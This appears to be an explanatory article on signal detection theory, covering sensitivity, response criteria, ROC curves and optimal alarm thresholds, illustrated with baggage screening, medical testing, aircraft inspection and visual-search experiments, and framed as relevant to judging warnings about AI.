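# Signal detection theory and AI risk: how well danger is recognised and when to sound the alarm

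## What two things does signal detection theory separate?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer uses noisy evidence to decide between two possible states of the world. It separates how well the observer tells the two states apart from how much evidence the observer requires before answering "yes". These can vary independently, but a record of right and wrong answers mixes them together. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory in the early 1950s out of work on radar and sonar, and researchers now apply it to eyesight, memory, medical diagnosis, baggage screening and machine-learning classifiers.

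The same split applies to warnings about artificial intelligence. Two people may judge the evidence about an AI system equally well and still disagree about raising an alarm because one of them wants stronger evidence first. Another person may be quick to raise alarms and also poor at telling dangerous systems from harmless ones. A single warning looks the same whoever gives it, so telling these cases apart takes a longer record of each person's judgements and some arithmetic.

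### One observer, four outcomes

In the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, the psychologist Michael Landy describes a person looking down a street on a foggy night. The person hears something like footsteps, sees a faint outline and perhaps smells a trace of perfume. Someone may or may not be approaching. The model assumes that the brain combines these clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number is higher on average when someone is there, but it varies between occasions because the fog shifts, people differ in shape and sound, and nerve cells don't always respond the same way to the same stimulus.

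Suppose the observer has to call out either "danger" or "safe". Four outcomes are possible.

| | Observer says "danger" | Observer says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| There is danger | Hit | Miss |
| There is none | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Each row adds up to 100%, so two figures are enough to summarise the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of dangerous cases that the observer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe cases flagged. Neither rate is very informative alone. Wixted (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines a person who studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" every time. That person scores a perfect 25, but so would an amnesiac who says "yes" to everything. Telling the two apart requires a test that also includes new faces.

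### Two curves and a criterion

Errors happen because danger and safety can produce the same evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye. In its hypothetical numbers, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A graph of how often each reading occurs shows two overlapping humps, one for healthy eyes and one for diseased eyes, and a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either.

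To treat like cases alike, a doctor picks a cutoff, say 30, called the criterion, and calls every reading at or above it positive. The hit rate is the share of diseased patients called positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy patients called positive. Lowering the criterion increases both rates, and raising it reduces them. Because the two groups' readings overlap, no criterion eliminates all errors. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the doctor needs better evidence, meaning readings that overlap less between the two groups.

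In the standard version of the theory both humps are normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The letter c stands for the distance from the point midway between the centres to the criterion, in the same units. A negative c means a lenient observer, for whom fairly weak evidence is enough to say "danger", and a positive c means a strict one. Both come straight from the two rates:

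d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84.1%) is 1 and z(15.9%) is −1.

The formulas are less mysterious than they look. If an observer flags 15.9% of safe cases, the criterion must stand one standard deviation above the centre of the safe curve, since 15.9% of a normal curve lies beyond that point. In general it stands −z(F) above the safe centre, and by the same reasoning z(H) below the danger centre. Adding the two distances gives the whole gap, d′. The midpoint is half of d′ above the safe centre; subtracting that half from −z(F) gives c. (Some writers, Landy among them, measure the criterion from the safe centre. Subtracting d′/2 from their figure gives the c used here.)

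### Three inspectors

Three inspectors check suitcases for weapons, and each sees a large number of dangerous and safe ones.

| Inspector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.3% | 30.9% | +1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| B | 69.1% | 6.7% | +0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | +0.5 |
| C | 69.1% | 30.9% | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Inspectors A and B have the same d′, which means they are equally good at telling suitcases with weapons from harmless ones, but A uses a looser criterion. A therefore catches many more weapons than B, but also stops nearly a third of harmless suitcases, while B stops one in fifteen. If B relaxed the criterion by one standard deviation, B's results would match A's. Comparing only their hit rates would wrongly suggest that A is the better inspector.

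B and C catch the same share of weapons, but C stops more than four times as many harmless suitcases because its evidence is worse. Its two curves are one standard deviation apart instead of two. A and C raise false alarms equally often, but A finds far more weapons. C is therefore the worst of the three however one weighs a missed weapon against a delayed passenger. The choice between A and B depends on that weighing and on how common weapons are, not on d′.

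The percentage of correct answers mixes the ability to discriminate with the readiness to raise the alarm, and it also depends on how common weapons are. If half the suitcases hold weapons, A and B are both right 81.2% of the time. If one in ten does, A drops to 71.5% and B climbs to 90.9%, although neither has changed. An inspector who waved every suitcase through would then score 90%. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, traces the percentage-correct score back at least to Finley's evaluation of tornado predictions in 1884. A year later, Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster with no ability to discriminate could score well by always giving the more common answer.

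The percentage of correct answers can mislead even when there are equal numbers of both kinds of case. Wixted compares a person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms to another with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, which looks like a difference in memory, but both have a d′ of about 2.

"Sensitivity" has a different meaning in medicine, where it is the hit rate, and "specificity" is the rate of correct rejections. A medical journal would therefore give A a sensitivity of 93.3% and both B and C a sensitivity of 69.1%. In signal detection theory, A and B both have a sensitivity of 2, and C has a sensitivity of 1. The difference matters when a document about testing for danger reports "high sensitivity", because an alarm that always rings has a sensitivity of 100% in the medical sense but zero in signal detection theory, since it doesn't distinguish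 danger from safety.

Signal detection theory separates skill from the tendency to say "danger", but a change in c doesn't show where a change in that tendency comes from. c measures the position of the criterion relative to the two curves, so moving both curves has the same effect on it as moving the criterion. Suppose a faulty scanner makes every suitcase look a little denser than it is. An inspector who keeps the same standard will now stop more suitcases, both dangerous and harmless, and c will fall as though the inspector had become more willing to say "danger". Witt et al. complain that researchers have often taken a change in the criterion as proof that people have changed how they decide, when the change may be in what they perceive.

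### The ROC curve

Each inspector can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the hit rate on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. As an inspector's criterion goes from very strict to very lenient, the point moves from the lower left corner, where the inspector flags nothing, to the upper right corner, where the inspector flags everything. This path is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In the standard model its equation is z(H) = z(F) + d′, so each value of d′ has its own curve. Pure guessing (d′ = 0) gives the straight diagonal, and greater skill (higher d′) bends the curve toward the upper left.

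On the graph, A and B are at different points on one curve, and C is on a lower curve. To match A's hit rate of 93.3%, C would have to stop 69.1% of all harmless suitcases. According to Landy, discriminability determines the curve and bias determines the point on it.

The same calculation applies to the mammogram example from Swets and colleagues. With a strict threshold, radiologists in the example detect 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a lenient one, they detect 95 and wrongly flag 50. The values of d′ are 1.68 and 1.64, close enough to treat as a single curve, so the lenient threshold increases both detections and false alarms without making radiologists any better or worse at reading the images.

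Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, prove that the slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the corresponding criterion, which is how many times more probable that strength of evidence is when there is danger than when there is none. At B's point the slope is about 2.7, so relaxing the criterion slightly raises the hit rate by about 2.7 percentage points for each point it adds to the false-alarm rate. At A's point the slope is about 0.37, so relaxing the criterion further adds far fewer hits for the same increase in false alarms. The best criterion depends on how common danger is and how bad each kind of error is.

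Experimenters can trace a whole ROC curve in a single session by asking people to rate each case, say from 1 ("sure it is safe") to 5 ("sure it is dangerous"), instead of repeatedly persuading them to change their standards. They first count only the 5s as "danger", then the 4s and 5s, and so on, which gives four pairs of rates. A stated probability can serve as such a rating. Only the order of the ratings affects the curve, so halving every probability a forecaster gave would not change her ROC curve. Telling dangerous cases from safe ones is therefore a separate skill from assigning accurate probabilities.

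The area under the curve, or AUC, measures discrimination as a single number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If an observer is shown pairs of cases, one dangerous and one safe, and always picks the case with the stronger evidence of danger, the AUC is the proportion of pairs they get right. Landy derives this equivalence for the standard model. A and B would pick correctly about 92% of the time and C about 76%. The observer needs no criterion in this task because exactly one of the two cases is dangerous.

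AUC also avoids a weakness of d′, whose formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Swets calls equal variance "a restrictive assumption not supported by data", and Ashby and Wenger report that many measured ROC curves are lopsided in a way that suggests a wider curve for signals. Suppose an observer's danger curve is centred 2 units above the safe curve and is one and a half times as wide. With the criterion half a unit above the safe centre, the formula gives a d′ of 1.5. If the criterion moves up one unit, the formula gives 1.83. The observer seems to have become more skilled but has only become stricter, and d′ is supposed to keep skill and strictness separate. Detecting the problem takes several points on the ROC curve, because a model with two quantities to fit always matches a single pair of rates perfectly.

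A spotless record over a few cases cannot establish how skilled an observer is. If an observer raises no false alarms in 20 safe cases, the false-alarm rate is zero, z(0) is minus infinity, and d′ is infinite. The usual correction is to add half a case to the false alarms and half a case to the correct rejections, which changes 0 in 20 to 0.5 in 21, or 2.4%. Wixted thinks results like this usually point to a fault in the test, such as too few cases or a task that is too easy.

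### From a limit of the senses to a movable criterion

The idea that perception is noisy is much older than signal detection theory. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics (the measurement of sensation), applied Gauss's theory of measurement error to the human mind. He reasoned that if a person sometimes judges the lighter of two weights to be the heavier, the feeling of heaviness must vary at random from trial to trial. He concluded that the frequency of these mistakes shows how far apart the two sensations are on average. According to *Rediscovering the Past* (Link, 1994), Fechner's theory was then forgotten, and signal detection theory later revived it and added response bias.

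The classical account of detection did not allow for response bias. As Ashby and Wenger describe it, the classical threshold was fixed and belonged to the sensory system, so "I did not see it" meant that the light had been too dim to get through. A "yes" when there was no light could only be a guess, and experimenters corrected for guessing. If the light gets through on a share p of the trials that contain one, and on the rest the observer guesses "yes" as often as on blank trials, then the hit rate is H = p + (1 − p)F, where F is the false-alarm rate. Rearranging gives p = (H − F)/(1 − F), the "corrected hit probability" that Swets found still in use in 1986.

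The correction gives badly misleading results for the inspectors. It puts A's true detection rate at 90% and B's at 67%, so an experimenter using the older method would conclude that A sees much better. On the signal detection account, they see equally well, and B's rate is lower because B is more cautious. Swets judged that threshold models of this kind clearly conflict with the data.

In the 1930s Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, arguing with Ronald Fisher over how to test a hypothesis, distinguished between rejecting the hypothesis that nothing is there when it is true (what signal detection theory calls a false alarm) and accepting it when it is false (a miss). Abraham Wald later built a general theory of statistical decision. The problem became urgent during the Second World War, when radar and sonar operators had to pick out weak signals from clutter. Ashby and Wenger think that the terms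 "hit", "miss", "false alarm" and "correct rejection" probably come from that setting, where someone had to decide, for example, whether to drop a depth charge on what might be an enemy submarine.

The mathematical theory took shape around 1953 and 1954 at the University of Michigan and at MIT. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) treated detection as an engineering problem. An observer receives a voltage that varies over a fixed interval and must decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They asked what method the observer should use and what receiver would carry it out, and they designed the ROC graph to go with their answer. Swets credits Birdsall with inventing it. They wanted a measure of accuracy that did not depend on how often signals occur or on which answer the observer tends to favour, because they regarded neither as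 part of the ability to discriminate.

Peterson and Birdsall belonged to Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, and their colleague Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied the mathematics to human perception (Acoustics Today, 2021). In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) analysed how people detect a flash of light against a uniformly lit background, and their work introduced d′ to psychology. On their account, a person who fails to report a dim flash may have received some evidence of it but judged that evidence too weak. The cutoff between "yes" and "no" is therefore set by the observer rather than the eye, and the observer can raise or lower it depending on how often flashes come and how serious each kind of mistake is.

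## Where should the threshold be set?

The choice between inspectors A and B depends on how common weapons are and how bad each kind of error is. Signal detection theory combines these two factors in a formula for the best criterion, the one whose errors do the least harm on average. Swets and colleagues credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox.

### Deriving the rule

Setting the threshold starts with assigning a cost to each of the four outcomes. The costs can be measured in money, lives or anything else, as long as all four use the same unit, and a benefit counts as a negative cost. The theory does not specify which costs to include. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) pointed out that the best cutoff for a medical test depends on whether the physician cares about health, money or the information the test provides.

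Let a be the extra loss from sounding the alarm when there is no danger, which is the loss from a false alarm minus the loss from a correct rejection. Let b be the extra loss from staying silent when there is danger, which is the loss from a miss minus the loss from a hit. Both are normally positive.

Now take all the occasions on which the evidence has some particular strength, x. Some are dangerous and some are safe, but they look the same to the observer, who has to treat them alike. Sounding the alarm on all of them saves b on each dangerous occasion and wastes a on each safe one. The number of dangerous occasions is proportional to P(danger) times the height of the danger curve at x, and the number of safe ones to P(safe) times the height of the safe curve. The alarm is therefore worth sounding when

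P(danger) × (height of danger curve) × b > P(safe) × (height of safe curve) × a

Rearranging, the observer should sound the alarm when the likelihood ratio (the height of the danger curve divided by that of the safe curve) exceeds

β* = [P(safe)/P(danger)] × [(cost of false alarm − cost of correct rejection)/(cost of miss − cost of hit)]

*Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) uses the example of a made-up disease that one person in ten has. It assigns a loss of 2 units to a correct diagnosis, 10 to a missed case, 1.78 to a false alarm and 0 to a correct all-clear. A false alarm is therefore 1.78 units worse than a correct all-clear (*a*), and a missed case is 8 units worse than a correct diagnosis (*b*). Healthy people outnumber sick people nine to one, so β* is 9 × 1.78/8, or about 2. The doctor should call a patient ill only if the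 test result is at least twice as probable in a sick person as in a healthy one.

With a d′ of 1, this doctor finds 42% of sick patients and wrongly flags 12% of healthy ones. The average cost is 0.85 units per patient, compared with 1.00 for a doctor who never diagnoses the disease and 1.80 for one who always does. A criterion midway between the two curves would find 69% of the sick, but the extra false alarms would raise the average cost to 0.94 units.

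The formula uses b rather than the full harm of a miss because an alarm can only reduce harm that someone can still prevent. Kaivanto and Steel note that if a disease has no effective treatment, a hit is nearly as bad as a miss. In that case b is small and β* is high, however terrible the disease.

Finding the criterion's position on the evidence scale requires the shape of the curves. Take two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, the safe one with its centre at 0 and the danger one with its centre at d′. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at x is then d′(x − d′/2). Setting this equal to ln β* and solving for x gives

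x* = d′/2 + ln β*/d′

The midpoint between the curves is d′/2, and c is the criterion's position relative to that point, so the best value of c is ln β*/d′. The criterion should be at the midpoint when β* is 1, above it when β* is larger and below it when β* is smaller. In the disease example, the best criterion is 0.69 above the midpoint.

### The probability at which to act

An observer can also combine the evidence with the prior first, and then ask whether the resulting probability of danger is high enough to act on. Odds make this easy. The odds of danger are P(danger)/P(safe), so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes's rule, the odds after seeing the evidence (the posterior odds) are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Multiplying both sides of the earlier rule by the prior odds removes the prior from the right-hand side, and the observer should sound the alarm when

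posterior odds > a/b

As a probability, the threshold is

p* = a/(a + b)

For the made-up disease, p* is 1.78/9.78, or 18%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the same principle for machine-learning classifiers, which should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost given the probabilities. The principle applies to any action, including a biopsy, a bag search or a restriction on an AI model.

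β* depends on both the prior and the payoffs, but p* depends only on the payoffs. If danger becomes rarer, the observer should demand stronger evidence but should still act at the same probability. If false alarms become more costly, both thresholds go up.

β* is the odds at p* divided by the prior odds, so it is the factor by which the evidence has to multiply the prior odds before the alarm is worth sounding. If the prior is above p*, β* is less than 1, and the observer should sound the alarm unless the evidence points clearly enough towards safety.

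*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives an example in which p* stays the same but the best criterion changes. A person with a d′ of 1 watches for a signal that is present half the time, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, so p* is one third. Working alone, the person should set the criterion 0.69 below the midpoint. The person then gets an automatic alert, also with a d′ of 1. When it sounds, the probability of a signal rises to 65% before the person looks, and the best criterion drops to 1.32 below the midpoint. When it stays silent, the probability falls to 27%, and the best criterion is 0.31 above the midpoint. In all three cases, evidence exactly at the criterion makes the probability of a signal one third.

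This also means that a criterion alone doesn't show what an observer values, because different combinations of values and beliefs about how common the danger is can produce the same hit and false-alarm rates. Inspector A's criterion corresponds to a β of 0.37 and B's to a β of 2.7. If both follow the rule and believe that one suitcase in ten holds a weapon, A stops a suitcase when the probability of a weapon reaches 4% and B when it reaches 23%. A then treats a missed weapon as about 24 times as bad as a needless stop, and B as about three times as bad. But they would have the same criteria if both treated a missed weapon as ten times as bad as a needless stop, and A thought about one suitcase in five held a weapon while B thought one in 28 did. In that case, both would stop a suitcase at a probability of 9%.

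### One cost ratio in three countries

Kaivanto and Steel apply the rule to tuberculosis. They use a cost ratio a/b of 1/400, which Lusted gave for the United States in 1971. This means that wrongly flagging a healthy person is 1/400 as bad as missing a sick one. Lusted got this figure by asking about the value of correct diagnoses and the cost of errors. His categories included the value to the patient and to society, but also the physician's fee, self-esteem and reputation with colleagues.

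A ratio of 1/400 makes p* equal to 1/401, or about 0.25%. Kaivanto and Steel keep the ratio constant across three populations to isolate the effect of the base rate, and they assume a test with a d′ of 1.

| | Base rate | β* | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 5.00 | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0.25% |
| Romania | 0.12% | 2.12 | 10.3% | 40.1% | 0.25% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | 0.28 | 78% | 96.4% | 0.25% |

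(The error rates are Kaivanto and Steel's. Solving the formula exactly gives slightly different false-alarm rates of 1.7%, 10.5% and 77.5%.)

The Zambian clinic flags 78% of its healthy patients and the American clinic fewer than 2%, even though both have the same test and the same values and act at the same probability, p*. The gap comes from how likely their patients are to have tuberculosis before the test, not from a greater fear of missing it among the Zambian doctors. An American patient's probability before the test is a fifth of p*, so the result has to multiply the odds by five before the doctor should flag the patient. A Zambian patient's is about three and a half times p*, so without a test the doctor should flag everyone, and the test is used to clear people.

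Conversely, using one criterion for groups with different base rates amounts to valuing their members differently. Kaivanto and Steel cite research showing that tuberculosis can be up to 17 times as common in American prisons as in the general population. If a prison doctor keeps the β of 5 that suits the general population, the doctor is treating a missed case in a prisoner, perhaps without intending to, as only about 23 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 400 times for everyone else.

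Kaivanto and Steel conclude that base rates influence the threshold much more than costs do. This may be true of many practical problems, because base rates of one in several thousand are common. But the formula multiplies the odds against danger by the cost ratio, so β* doesn't change if those odds become a hundred times longer and b becomes a hundred times larger. An enormous loss can therefore offset a tiny probability, and the result depends on the actual numbers, which can be hard to estimate.

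### Better evidence also moves the criterion

β* and p* are the same for a good test and a bad one, but x* changes with d′. Kaivanto and Steel demonstrate this with lead poisoning, using costs that DeBaun and Sox estimated in 1991 from medical bills and lost human capital. A hit costs $4,361, a miss $6,159, a false alarm $168 and a correct rejection $63. So a is $105, b is $1,798, and p* is 5.5%. About 12% of the people at risk had lead poisoning at the time, which is above p*, and β* comes to 0.43.

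Putting that β* into the formula for x* gives the following results for tests of different quality.

| d′ | x* | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.45 | 93% | 97% |
| 1 | −0.35 | 64% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 28% | 92% |
| 3 | 1.22 | 11% | 96% |

The base rate and the penalties for errors are the same in every row, but the best criterion moves by more than two and a half standard deviations. An institution that improved its test but kept its old criterion would lose much of the benefit.

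As the test improves, the hit rate falls before it rises. With a very poor test, the best policy is to flag almost everybody, which catches almost every case. With a somewhat better test, it is best to clear more people, a few of whom turn out to be ill. Kaivanto and Steel point out that better evidence doesn't necessarily reduce both kinds of error, even for an observer who always uses the best criterion. The average loss from errors does fall, however. In this example, a false-alarm rate of 5% would be best only with a d′ of about 3.7.

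Few tests are that good. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns reproduce a list of typical d′ values: 0.8 for eyewitness identification of faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 1.5 for forecasts of rain in Chicago and 2.0 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. They add that values of 3 or more are rare.

### When the evidence is weak

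The formula for x* divides ln β* by d′, so when d′ is small, even a moderate β* puts the criterion far from the midpoint. Suppose d′ is 0.2, well below anything on that list, and β* is 5. Then x* is 0.1 + 1.61/0.2, or about 8.1 standard deviations above the centre of the safe curve. Only about one dangerous case in a quadrillion produces evidence that strong, so the observer practically never sounds the alarm. If β* is 1/5, x* is about −7.9 and the observer practically always sounds it.

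| d′ | Hits, β* = 5 | False alarms, β* = 5 | Hits, β* = 1/5 | False alarms, β* = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 13% | 2% | 98% | 87% |
| 2 | 58% | 4% | 96% | 42% |
| 3 | 83% | 2% | 98% | 17% |

When d′ is 0.2, two observers can see the same evidence, read it equally well, follow the rule perfectly and still do opposite things every time, because their priors and payoffs almost entirely determine what they do. When d′ is 3, the same difference in β* still affects their behaviour, but both observers catch most of the dangerous cases and sound no alarm in most of the safe ones. Kaivanto and Steel find more generally that the balance between misses and false alarms becomes less sensitive to costs and base rates as d′ rises.

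Weak evidence hardly changes the odds of danger. With a d′ of 0.2, only about one safe case in 44 gives a reading more than two standard deviations above the safe centre, yet a reading at that point multiplies the odds of danger by less than 1.5. A reading two standard deviations below the safe centre divides them by about 1.5. For an observer with a p* of 10%, readings between these two points can change the decision only if the prior is between about 7% and 14%. With a lower prior, the observer stays silent for any reading in this range, and with a higher one, the observer sounds the alarm.

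Physicians face a similar problem when they decide whether a test is worth doing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease, taking into account the test's reliability and risks. Below the "testing" threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the physician should treat without testing. A test is useful only between the two, and this range narrows as the test becomes less informative.

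Two people who disagree about whether weak evidence justifies an alarm might therefore settle the matter by finding better evidence, or by comparing their priors and their views of how harmful false alarms and misses would be. They are unlikely to settle it by studying the same evidence more closely.

### Thresholds set without this reasoning

Many institutions have chosen thresholds without considering base rates or the consequences of errors. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) complained that people in many important fields did not even appreciate the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. His two main examples were blood tests for HIV and inspections for cracks in aircraft.

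The HIV tests measured a physical quantity on a continuous scale, and each manufacturer chose its own cutoff. Swets and colleagues compared three widely used tests. The first caught 95% of infected samples and wrongly flagged 17% of uninfected ones. The second caught 92% and flagged 5%, and the third caught 79% and flagged 12%, worse than the second on both counts. The first two tests had the same AUC, 0.97, but their β values were 0.40 and 1.20. Swets and colleagues found no published reasons for these cutoffs, though there were hints that manufacturers had tried to maximise the percentage of correct answers. Maximising that percentage means counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which makes p* 50%.

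Manufacturers set the tests' cutoffs for screening donated blood and left them unchanged when the tests were later used to diagnose people. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, object that a false alarm does more harm in diagnosis, where it sends a frightened, uninfected person for more tests, than in screening, where it wastes a pint of clean blood. Diagnosis therefore needed a different p*.

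The base rates also differed: about 30 in every 100,000 low-risk blood donors had the virus, compared with 45,000 in every 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that, with constant costs, the best β would range from about 3,000 for the first group to nearly 1 for the second. The actual cutoffs did not vary between the groups. On the second test, a borderline result counted as positive for both, although it meant a probability of infection of about 1 in 2,800 for a low-risk donor and about 1 in 2 for a visitor to a methadone clinic.

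Among company employees, about 0.3% of whom had HIV, someone who tested positive on both the screening test and the confirmatory test still had only a 13% chance of being infected. That may well be enough to justify another test, but it is hardly enough to tell someone that they have HIV. The two actions have different consequences, so they have different values of p*. By 2000, the confirmatory tests had improved and new treatments had made early diagnosis much more valuable. Swets and colleagues then argued for testing almost every adult.

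Another way to avoid the calculation is to fix the false-alarm rate in advance. Many scientific fields do this by calling a result significant only if a result that strong would occur at most 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Kaivanto and Steel show what this convention assumes about the relative harm of false positives and misses, though whether scientists should be the ones to weigh those harms is a separate question. For a study with a d′ of 2, a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to a β of 3.63, so 5% is the best rate only if the odds against an effect, multiplied by a/b, equal 3.63. In a field where six hypotheses are false for every true one, and a false positive is twice as bad as a miss, β* is 12 and the best false-alarm rate for such a study is close to 1%.

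Some philosophers argue for relaxing the conventional 5% significance threshold where a miss is far worse than a false positive. Kaivanto and Steel reply that this argument is incomplete without a base rate. Even if a miss were ten times as bad as a false positive, 5% would still be the right threshold for a study with a d′ of 2 in a field with about 36 false hypotheses for every true one.

A seemingly good detector can also be useless when the base rate is low. The US Federal Aviation Administration once considered a device that would find 95% of plastic explosives in luggage and wrongly flag only 5% of harmless bags. Swets and colleagues report an estimate that it would produce 5 million false alarms for every real bomb. Its alarms would be worth acting on only if missing a bomb were more than 5 million times as bad as searching a bag needlessly, and we can't judge that from the 95% and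 5% figures.

Airport security also violates the rule's assumption that the danger doesn't respond to the criterion. Officials at the US Transportation Security Administration told Scurich and colleagues that they don't use a fixed cutoff to select passengers for quicker screening. They select at random, with better odds for passengers who seem less risky, so that attackers can't learn which passengers always get through. If attackers didn't respond to the policy, it would do worse than a fixed cutoff, because it sometimes means choosing the worse option for a given passenger. It makes sense only if it deters or confuses attackers enough to compensate.

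In aircraft inspection, high stakes and a low base rate push the criterion in opposite directions. A missed crack in a wing may kill everyone on board, while a false alarm takes a sound plane out of service, which favours a lenient criterion. But cracks are rare, so a very lenient criterion would ground an unworkable number of sound planes. Suppose one wing in 10,000 has a crack and missing it is 10,000 times as bad as grounding a sound plane. The two figures cancel out, so β* is about 1 and the criterion belongs at the midpoint.

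In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had 121 technicians check them for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents (an electrical method). The technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Accuracy also varied between bases, with average AUCs from about 0.55 at the worst to 0.95 at the best, but technicians at the same base were about equally accurate. Swets and colleagues saw no sign in the later literature that anyone had responded by giving the technicians a common threshold.

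## Do people and language models behave as the theory says?

If signal detection theory describes observers correctly, changing only the payoffs or base rates should move the criterion and leave d′ unchanged. The theory also gives the best position for the criterion, ln β*/d′ from the midpoint, but an observer could fit the description without putting the criterion there. Experiments on people support the separation of d′ from the criterion fairly well, but they also show that people move the criterion less than is optimal.

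### The same flash, different answers

In the most direct test, an observer gets the same faint signal in several blocks of trials, with a different reason to say "yes" in each block. Each block yields one pair of hit and false-alarm rates. If only the criterion has moved, all the pairs should lie on one ROC curve. A figure in *Detection and Discrimination of Environmental Change* illustrates how responses move along a single curve when the payoffs change but the signal stays the same.

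Swets, Tanner and Birdsall (1961) obtained their curves with less work, by asking for ratings. Four observers looked for a flash of light and rated their confidence on a six-step scale, making nearly 1,200 observations. *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (Swets, 1986) plots the results with z(H) and z(F) on the axes instead of the hit and false-alarm rates. The standard model predicts a straight line with a slope of 1 on such a graph, and d′ is the line's height above the diagonal.

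Straight lines fitted the data reasonably well, though one of the four fits was borderline, so the observers behaved as if they had a movable criterion. The slopes were 0.71, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.89. A slope below 1 means the curve for signals is wider than the curve for blank trials, here by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4.

Other tasks give other slopes. In the experiments that Swets collected, memory for words gave 0.67 and 0.71, memory for smells gave 1.0 to 1.1, and pigeons pecking at coloured lights gave mostly 0.5 to 1.0. In one experiment, the researcher chose two distributions with equal spreads and used them to place dots along a file card, and people learned from feedback which distribution each dot came from. The slope was about 1.05, which suggests that the method recovers equal spreads when they exist.

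The slope matters whenever someone claims that d′ "stayed constant". If the spreads are unequal, a d′ calculated from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates changes even when only the criterion moves. As an observer becomes readier to say "yes", this d′ falls if the slope is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

Unequal spreads also create an oddity in the theory. If the danger curve is wider than the safe curve, it is higher at both ends of the scale, so extremely weak evidence favours danger, as extremely strong evidence does. An ideal observer would then need two criteria. Swets regards this as a theoretical flaw with little practical importance, since it affects only the edges of the graph.

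### Searching for things that are hardly ever there

Airport screeners and radiologists look for targets that appear in well under 1% of cases. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) cut the share of displays with a target from 50% to 1%. The targets in such searches don't vanish, unlike the flashes in older studies of watchkeeping. A screener can keep looking at an image for as long as he or she likes, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out.

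The theory predicts more misses when targets are rare, even for a perfect decision-maker. Suppose that when half the displays contain a target, a searcher misses 7% of targets and raises false alarms on 7% of the other displays. This gives a d′ of 2.95 and a criterion at the midpoint. If only 1% of displays contain a target and all errors count equally, β* rises from 1 to 99, and the best criterion misses 53% of targets. By that standard, a searcher who misses 30% is still too willing to say "yes". But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β* returns to 1 and the criterion should stay at the midpoint. The laboratory result is alarming for airports because the searchers seem to respond to rarity as though they were trying to maximise the number of correct answers.

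False alarms help to show whether the criterion moved or the searchers got worse. If this imaginary searcher's d′ stays at 2.95 while misses rise to 30%, false alarms should fall from 7% to 0.8%. If d′ has dropped, they should fall less or not at all. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) concluded that the criterion had moved while sensitivity stayed the same. Several attempts to get people to adopt a better criterion failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. People kept the better criterion for a while afterwards, when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

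In a search, however, "criterion" may cover more than one thing. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) lists two likely causes of the extra misses. People demand stronger evidence before they call an object a target, and they give up too early when they haven't found anything. Someone who stops before looking at the corner with the knife in it misses the knife because they never saw the evidence, not because they judged it too weak. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds a third possibility, that people who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times get into the habit of pressing that key quickly.

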